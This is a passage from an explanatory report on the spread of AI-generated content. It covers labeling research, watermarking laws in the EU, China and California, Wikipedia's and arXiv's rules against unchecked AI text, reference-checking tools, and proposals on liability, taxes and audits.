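Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested AI labels on headlines in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. The labels lowered headlines' perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling headlines false, and it seemed to arise because people assumed that AI had written the whole article without human supervision.

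Labels may weaken arguments less than they weaken headlines. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants were told that AI wrote the message, some were told that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. Most believed the labels, but the labels didn't significantly change how persuasive the messages were. On average, the messages shifted opinions by nearly ten percentage points. Readers can judge an argument by its content, but a headline alone gives them little to judge besides its source.

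Labels on some items can also make the unlabeled ones seem more credible. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named this *The Implied Truth Effect* in a 2020 paper about warnings on false news. In one of their experiments, participants considered sharing 29.8% of false headlines when none had a warning. When some did, they considered sharing 16.1% of the false headlines with a warning and 36.2% of those without one. If those two rates stayed the same however many headlines had warnings, warnings would reduce the sharing of false headlines only if they covered more than about 32% of them:

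(36.2 − 29.8) / (36.2 − 16.1) ≈ 0.32

Those warnings said that a story was false, but AI labels can have a similar effect. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed over 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union. Labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the accompanying claims, whether those claims were true or false. Labeling some images also made people more likely to believe false claims that accompanied human-made images. Labels can therefore lead people to trust unlabeled content too much, even when every label is correct.

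Labels may also drive audiences away. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that AI made the content. If so, publishers who label honestly will lose readers to those who don't, unless a law or a platform requires everyone to label.

### Deezer's rules for AI music

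The music streaming service Deezer labels tracks it identifies as fully AI-generated and leaves them out of its recommendations, so its policy does not depend on listeners noticing the label. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, generated to collect royalties.

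These figures show that tracks can be uploaded in large numbers without being played much. They do not show how much of the gap between uploads and listening is due to Deezer's policy, because most new music attracts few listeners whoever makes it. A better test would compare similar tracks with and without the exclusion.

Detection is easier to rely on when half of uploads are AI-generated. With the example detector's error rates, about 99% of flags would be correct. But on a day with 90,000 human-made uploads, a 1% false alarm rate would still hide 900 of them from recommendations, so musicians would need a way to appeal.

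A search engine could treat AI-written pages the same way, but it would lose useful information. A song is neither true nor false, and a listener may reasonably prefer human music for its own sake. But someone looking up a drug's side effects needs an accurate page, which may be an AI translation of a sound one. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that search and recommendation systems should reward verified human origin and a wider range of ideas. That might slow the spread of repetitive text, but a signature cannot prove that the signer wrote the page without AI or checked its facts.

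### The new labeling laws

The European Union, China and California all now require some marking of AI-generated content.

| Law | Start date | Main duties | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026, for marking by older systems | AI providers mark output; organizations label deepfakes and some text | Covered |
| China's labeling measures | September 1, 2025 | Visible labels and hidden metadata; platforms check for them | Covered |
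| California AI Transparency Act | August 2, 2026 | Large providers put hidden disclosures in content and offer a free detection tool | Not covered |

Under Article 50(2), companies that provide generative AI systems must make their output detectable as artificial and mark it in a form that software can read. The later deadline applies to systems on the market before August 2, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the systems it affects. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

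Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). For most images, audio and video, the code requires both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, usually for free. They may restrict text detectors to expert users, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because the results can be misleading, so ordinary readers may have no way to check text for a watermark.

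Even an expert must currently check with each company separately. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says the code gives providers until February 2, 2027, to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared system that sends each query to the right detector. It also says that no existing technique meets all four of the law's requirements, which are effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability.

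Article 50(4) separately requires organizations that use AI to put visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. According to Paul Weiss, another law firm, the text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody takes responsibility for it. William Fry, an Irish firm, says the Commission's guidelines define review as a substantive examination that includes fact-checking, and that automated checks do not count. This exemption does more for accuracy than any other rule on marking and labeling, because a publisher can avoid the label by checking the facts. But it does not apply to AI-written marketing pages on subjects of no public interest, which probably make up much of the AI text on the web.

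China's rules place more duties on platforms. If a file's hidden metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must tell users. If there is no metadata but the uploader declares AI use or the platform finds signs of it, the platform must label the file as possibly or probably AI-generated. California's law applies to providers with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio. A 2025 amendment adds duties for large platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

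### Evidence on compliance

Before these laws took effect, voluntary marking was inconsistent. In a 2025 study of 50 widely used AI image generators, Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38%. That year, the publication Indicator made 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms, and the platforms correctly labeled only about 30% of them.

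By the end of July 2026, participation in the European code had grown to about 190 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). The Commission's published list of signatories does not include xAI, Midjourney or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do.

By early December 2026, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models that watermark text. Six of the older ones may not do so reliably when users change the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. OpenAI's approach is narrower. *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026) reported in October that the company would start in the European Union and watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Customers who build products on OpenAI's models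 can choose whether to use the watermark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations and says researchers will get access to its detector first. These are the companies' own accounts, and the deadline for older systems has only just passed, so they are limited evidence of compliance across the industry.

Downloadable models will be the hardest to cover. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out that the European code only encourages model developers to build in marking, because Article 50 applies to complete AI systems. Someone who runs a downloaded model privately can leave the watermark out. The firm also finds it unclear who would be liable if someone strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it online. China's internet regulator reported in February 2026 that it had penalized more than 13,000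 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabeled AI content. These figures show active enforcement, but also that many people were ignoring the rules.

### Filtering training data by origin

AI developers could also use marks to keep AI-written text out of training data, or at least limit its share. This might help prevent model collapse, which is much milder when enough human text remains. But signed records are of little use for plain text, and each developer holds only its own watermark key. Google could search a web archive for Gemini's output but would need OpenAI's cooperation to find ChatGPT's.

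The simplest evidence of human origin is an early archive date. Pages archived before late 2022 are almost certainly human-written, but they contain nothing about later events. Training only on these pages would avoid AI-written text but leave the developer with an increasingly outdated model.

*SynthSentry* offers a way to screen newer text that has no marks. The method compares batches of documents with older human writing on three measures: how varied the vocabulary is, how many rare phrases appear, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. AI-written text tends to be less varied and to produce less disagreement. Some human writing is also repetitive, and with a simple threshold the method wrongly flagged 21% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical samples. The target was 5%. Better calibration reduced the rate to about 4%, although most of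 the samples came from templates rather than real documents.

The study did not show that screening improves a model. The researchers put eight invented facts into a small collection that was 70% synthetic and trained a model on it. Without filtering, the model recalled seven or eight of the facts, depending on the kind of synthetic text, so filtering could do little to improve recall. Filtering out three-quarters of the collection reduced recall to five or six facts because the filter began deleting the documents that contained them. Screening was also slow, taking at least 155 days of processor-core time per billion tokens, though better hardware and software would reduce this.

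Filtering by origin can also remove the wrong text. It would discard AI-generated mathematics that a program had checked and articles that people wrote and had Claude translate, while keeping human-written pages full of errors. The European code encourages companies to record the AI system, its provider and the time of creation, but it has no field for whether anyone verified the facts.

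## What rules and institutions could protect the commons?

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that people had shared successfully for generations with others that had failed. Most of the successful ones had eight features, which Ostrom called design principles. The principles don't guarantee success, but a 2010 review of 91 studies by Michael Cox and colleagues found good support for them. The open web as a whole meets few of the principles, although some of its communities meet most.

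| Principle | What it requires | Does the open web meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource and where it ends | No. Anyone can publish, often anonymously |
| Locally fitted rules | Rules suit local conditions and balance what people take with what they contribute | Only within individual sites |
| Participation | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | No. Search and AI companies set many of the rules |
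| Monitoring | Monitors are users or answer to them | In part. Anyone can check a public page, but not a private chat |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offenses | No. Offenders can return under new names |
| Cheap dispute resolution | Users can settle conflicts quickly and locally | Only within individual sites. Courts are slow and expensive |
| Right to organize | Governments let users make their own rules | In some countries. Turkey blocked Wikipedia from 2017 to 2020 |
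| Nested levels | Small groups handle local matters within larger organizations | In part. Sites share some tools and records |

Sanctions fail on the open web largely because sites can't enforce boundaries that keep banned users out. A banned spammer who can open a new account in ten minutes loses that time and whatever reputation the old account had earned. A site can increase that loss by restricting what new accounts may do.

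Communities with their own rules can do better. *Polycentric Information Commons* (Mindel, 2018) adapted Ostrom's work to wikis, open-source software and other online projects. In polycentric governance, several groups make decisions, each with some independence. The paper proposed four governance practices, including regulating boundaries and adapting rules in small steps. It found that polycentric governance helped open collaborations end episodes of "information pollution" sooner.

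### How Wikipedia handles AI text

Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules, an example of both local fit and nested levels. In February 2026, almost two-thirds of those voting on the German-language edition approved a ban on AI-generated articles, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. English-language editors adopted a similar rule on March 20. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it. Their previous rule had covered only new articles generated from scratch.

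Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits editors from using a model to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own prose, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. Separate rules cover translation. Style alone does not justify sanctions, because some people naturally write like a chatbot.

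The rules respond to an imbalance in effort. Someone who pastes a chatbot's article into Wikipedia spends a minute on it and may leave a volunteer with an hour of checking. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract in which contributors take enough care that others don't have to clean up after them. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that volunteers need to be able to delete bogus content as quickly as others can generate it.

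Since August 2025, Wikipedia administrators have been able to delete some AI-generated articles without the usual week of discussion. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* lists the signs that qualify, such as a leftover chatbot phrase ("Here is your Wikipedia article on") or references that do not exist or have nothing to do with the subject. 林 (2026) explains in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that even a high score from an AI detector is not enough. Harder cases go to a public noticeboard, where volunteers examine the editor's other contributions and open the cited sources. In an article on a species of beetle, they found AI-written passages that cited real but irrelevant works in German and French. The French one was about a different organism.

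Wikipedia's volunteers can also remove text without checking it if its author has a history of AI use. The guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content limits this to edits that match the author's known AI edits in timing and pattern, and requires a link to a discussion that justifies the removal. If the author is an article's only significant contributor, an uninvolved administrator may delete the article after five days without objection. Anyone may restore the text if they first check it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

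Presumptive removal shifts the work of checking a text from the volunteer who doubts it to the person who wants to keep it. Its value depends on how much of the text is sound. Suppose checking a passage takes 20 minutes and a sound passage is worth 40 minutes of volunteers' time. If an editor has added 100 passages and a fifth are sound, checking them all takes 2,000 minutes and saves material worth 800. If four-fifths are sound, checking saves material worth 3,200 minutes, so removing everything without review would destroy more than it saves.

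The strongest objection to Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated text is that it prohibits a generated paragraph even when an editor has verified every sentence, but doesn't cover careless writing done by hand. The European labeling rules exempt AI text that a person has reviewed and takes responsibility for. Wikipedia could make the same exception, but it would have to trust anonymous contributors who claim to have checked their text.

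Experience with student editors suggests that such trust would often be misplaced. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university classes write for Wikipedia, ran a detector on 3,078 new articles created through its programs since 2022. The detector flagged 178, or about 6%, according to hapticpaper's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). Invented references were fairly rare in the flagged articles. More often, a real source did not support the claim. Staff spent much time moving drafts out of the encyclopedia, cutting articles to a few lines or recommending deletion.

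Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) quotes Oliver Wunsch, an art historian at Boston College, who has found at least one claim that failed verification in every student text flagged by an AI detector. He was looking for failures in texts already under suspicion, and human-written articles contain unsupported claims too. But the finding supports using a detector to decide what to check first, which is how Wiki Education uses it.

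Even careful editors may unknowingly cite unreliable AI-written sources. The French news outlet Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites of largely AI-generated text. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia found over 30,000 references to 2,187 of these sites. A statement that cites such a site may still be true. Checking 30,000 references at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, so a shared list that shows editors where to look is valuable public infrastructure.

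Volunteers do most of the work of checking Wikipedia. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) quotes co-founder Jimmy Wales calling hallucination "very, very bad" even in newer models. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) reports that Wales does want AI agents to alert editors to news they might miss. He also wants AI companies to pay their "fair share" of the cost of the requests they send to Wikipedia's servers. Several technology companies have agreed to pay, and Wikipedia has begun blocking some of those that behave badly. These payments help cover bandwidth, but they do not compensate volunteers for the time they spend checking articles.

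### Penalties at arXiv, conferences and journals

Scholars usually publish under their own names and depend on their reputations, so a ban hurts them more than it would an anonymous spammer. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for submissions with indisputable evidence that the authors had not checked a model's output, such as invented references. ArXiv bans the authors for a year, and afterward they may post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted. Badalova and Mayr cite the ban as an example of a more rigorous response.

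arXiv's one-year ban departs from Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions because a first offense brings the full penalty. It may also fall on a co-author who never saw the reference list, or on someone who copied an invented reference from a database in good faith. After the year ends, journals and conferences take on some of the checking, because their reviewers must approve the author's papers before arXiv will accept them.

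Conferences can refuse papers after reviewers have accepted them. The organizers of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, checked the final versions of accepted papers and found references to nonexistent works in more than 100. They issued a statement on rejecting such papers. The check took place before publication, but after reviewers had already spent their time on the papers.

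Journals more often find the problem after publication. On July 6, 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) retracted a commentary on the aging brain that it had published nine months earlier. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the commentary's two authors asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers (the numbers that a biomedical database assigns to articles) into formatted references and did not check the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The authors had also used AI to generate a figure, which the journal's policy forbids.

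Other retractions had wider consequences. In December 2025, a journal retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong because AI had invented some of its references. The University of Hong Kong said that the senior author had given up administrative posts and that the first author, a doctoral student, would go through its disciplinary process. In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper containing invented references by an American high school student who had used AI to find and understand sources. The journal also found signs of peer review manipulation.

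Editors and researchers disagree about when to retract papers with fabricated references. Howard Bauchner of Boston University argued in the *Lancet* that any such paper should be retracted. Topaz and colleagues recommend a prompt correction or retraction if the invented references affect a paper's conclusions. Their approach fits Ostrom's principle better. If one of 80 references is invented and no conclusion depends on it, a correction removes the false reference and keeps the research.

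A retraction also does little about the papers that have already cited the work. A study of ChatGPT in education appeared in May 2025, and its journal retracted it in April 2026 because of flaws in the research. By then it had 504 citations, 262 of them in journals from the same publisher, according to the flyingpenguin blog post *Integrity Breach*. *Integrity Breach* found no sign that the publisher was following up on the papers that relied on the study. Some reference-management software now warns users when they cite a retracted paper, but this helps only with future citations.

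### Why detection matters more than severity

Many journals now have policies on AI, but these seem to have changed little. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers in a study published in PNAS in March 2026. About 70% of the journals had adopted an AI policy, usually one that required authors to disclose AI use. The use of AI in writing grew at similar rates in journals with and without a policy. He and Bu also searched the full text of roughly 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed AI use.

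The missing disclosures are stronger evidence that the policies failed than the growth in AI use, which a disclosure rule permits. If even a tenth of those 75,000 papers used AI, only about 1% of the authors who used it disclosed it. Authors gain nothing by disclosing and risk a reviewer's suspicion, and journals can rarely prove that someone failed to disclose.

A simple calculation shows what it would take for penalties to make authors check their references. Suppose checking takes 80 minutes, and one unchecked paper in 20 contains an invented reference. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had acted on only 1.6% of affected papers. If that were the chance of being caught, skipping the check would lead to a penalty 0.05 × 0.016 = 0.08% of the time. To deter a purely self-interested author, the penalty would have to be worth more than

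80 minutes / 0.0008 = 100,000 minutes

or nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year. If publishers caught 90% of invented references, a penalty worth about 30 hours would be enough. Better detection therefore makes milder, graduated penalties possible. Many authors check from conscience or pride, and publishers may yet act on more of the papers in the audit, so the real numbers are less extreme.

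### What reference-checking tools can catch

Automated tools could make detection more likely, but the free ones make many mistakes. Badalova and Mayr tested five on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, mismatched authors and works they could not verify.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
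|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef did no better than chance, flagging sound references about as often as faulty ones. This may be because it was designed for papers in one conference's format. The tools' other errors came from misread PDFs, incomplete records and works missing from the databases they search. The percentages are rough because they come from only three documents.

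As with detectors of AI text, a flag is less likely to be correct when the target is rare. If 0.27% of references are invented, as Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central, and a tool performs as RefChecker did here, only about one flag in 190 would point to an invented reference. Some of the others would point to real errors in a reference's details, but most would be false alarms. Anyone who automatically rejected papers with flagged references would reject nearly all papers.

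Who checks the flags therefore matters as much as the software. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers and the tool wrongly flags 20 references in each. At two minutes per flag, the organizers would need about 6,700 hours to clear them. If authors ran the tool before submitting, each would spend 40 minutes, or less if they had the cited works at hand. The organizers could then check a random sample and penalize authors who had ignored a real problem.

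Authors can also avoid most of these errors by copying references from a database instead of generating them. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search to write references for 931 real papers. The models, which newer ones have since replaced, got every detail right in only 50.9% of them, and their accuracy was almost 28 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. The share of fully correct references rose to 78.3% when the models revised each one against an official record.

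Copying the bibliographic record leaves even less room for error. Ordinary reference software could have produced the reference list in the retracted PNAS commentary without a language model, because the identifiers already at hand led to the correct records.

Large publishers can afford to check more. A spokesperson for the *Science* journals said the journals already use automated tools and had found no invented references in their published papers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also have tools for verifying references, while the publisher PLOS was still exploring options. Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder. A Wikipedia volunteer has built a tool to do this, but it makes mistakes.

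### Making the source of errors pay

Volunteers, reviewers and nonprofit staff do much of the work of checking for AI-generated errors, although other people and companies caused them. Liability would shift the burden to those responsible by letting people sue over false AI output. Such lawsuits work best when one person suffers a loss that a court can measure. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares.

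In 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, and Walters could not show any harm. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, cover software, but they compensate people only for injury, damaged property and lost data. They leave out the small, widely shared errors that the legal duty proposed by Wachter and colleagues is meant to cover.

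Strict liability could also hurt small publishers. A large AI company can hire lawyers and buy insurance, but a local newspaper that uses AI to translate council minutes might stop translating them. Readers would then lose translations that were mostly accurate.

A government can tax a harmful action even if no victim sues. Economists recommend setting the tax equal to the harm that the action does to others. In the earlier example of 100 authors, an unchecked draft did 30 units of harm to the group, but its author bore only 0.3 of them, so a tax of 29.7 units would make the author bear the equivalent of all 30. But the group would have to know which authors had skipped the check, and a government would have to put a price on the harm.

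Taxing AI text by volume would be easier to administer than taxing it by measured error rate, but much less useful. Suppose each false page does 100 units of harm, and 1% of one company's pages are false, compared with 5% of another's. The average harm per page is 1 unit for the first company and 5 for the second. A flat tax of 3 units per page would overcharge the first company, undercharge the second and give neither a reason to improve. A tax based on measured error rates would reward accuracy, unlike the proposed cap on how accurate AI advice may be.

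Such a tax would need independent audits, which would be useful even without the tax. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a random sample of 1,000 answers will usually measure that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. If each answer takes 15 minutes to check, the audit would take 250 hours, a small task for a company with millions of users but a burden for a small company. The European Union's Digital Services Act already makes the largest platforms and search engines pay for yearly independent audits of their compliance with the law.

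Auditors who depend on a company for their fees may go easy on it, and a company that can predict an audit's questions can prepare for them. A regulator could reduce both problems by choosing the auditor and drawing the questions at random from those users actually ask. It would also have to protect users' privacy and include neglected subjects, where errors last longest, in the sample.

A duty to correct known errors would cost AI companies less than a duty to prevent all errors, because they would have to act only when someone reported a mistake with evidence. European data protection law already gives people a right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. In 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI because ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's birthday wrong and the company had said it could not correct the error. Some corrections are easier now that chatbots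 can retrieve information from outside sources.

People could abuse a duty to correct by reporting true statements that embarrass them, so companies would have to hear both sides before changing an answer. Governments could abuse it more seriously. Under a 2019 Singaporean law, any minister can order a person or website to publish a correction notice, and the recipient must comply before a court hears an appeal. One of the first orders went to an opposition politician. A safer rule would require AI companies to correct only those answers that their cited sources do not support. Someone would have to read the source to apply this rule, but it would not require an official ruling on what is true.

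Unlike the remedies above, public funding can pay people to write reliable pages on neglected subjects. It suits archives, reference works and fact-checking because their benefits reach people who never pay for them. But it also makes recipients dependent on whoever provides the money. In 2025 the US Congress canceled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for public broadcasting. Private funding can disappear as quickly. In January of that year, Meta announced that it would end its program with American fact-checkers. Endowments, multiyear grants and several independent funders would make it harder for any one funder to control the work.

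Shared tools may be the least controversial use of public money, since they cut costs for small publishers without requiring officials to judge any claim. If reference-checking software costs $10,000 a year, a publisher with 10,000 papers pays $1 per paper and a journal with 50 papers pays $200. A common service could charge both the same low price per paper. Crossref, a nonprofit that publishers created to register DOIs, is a precedent. In 2023 it acquired Retraction Watch's database of retracted papers and made it free for anyone to use.
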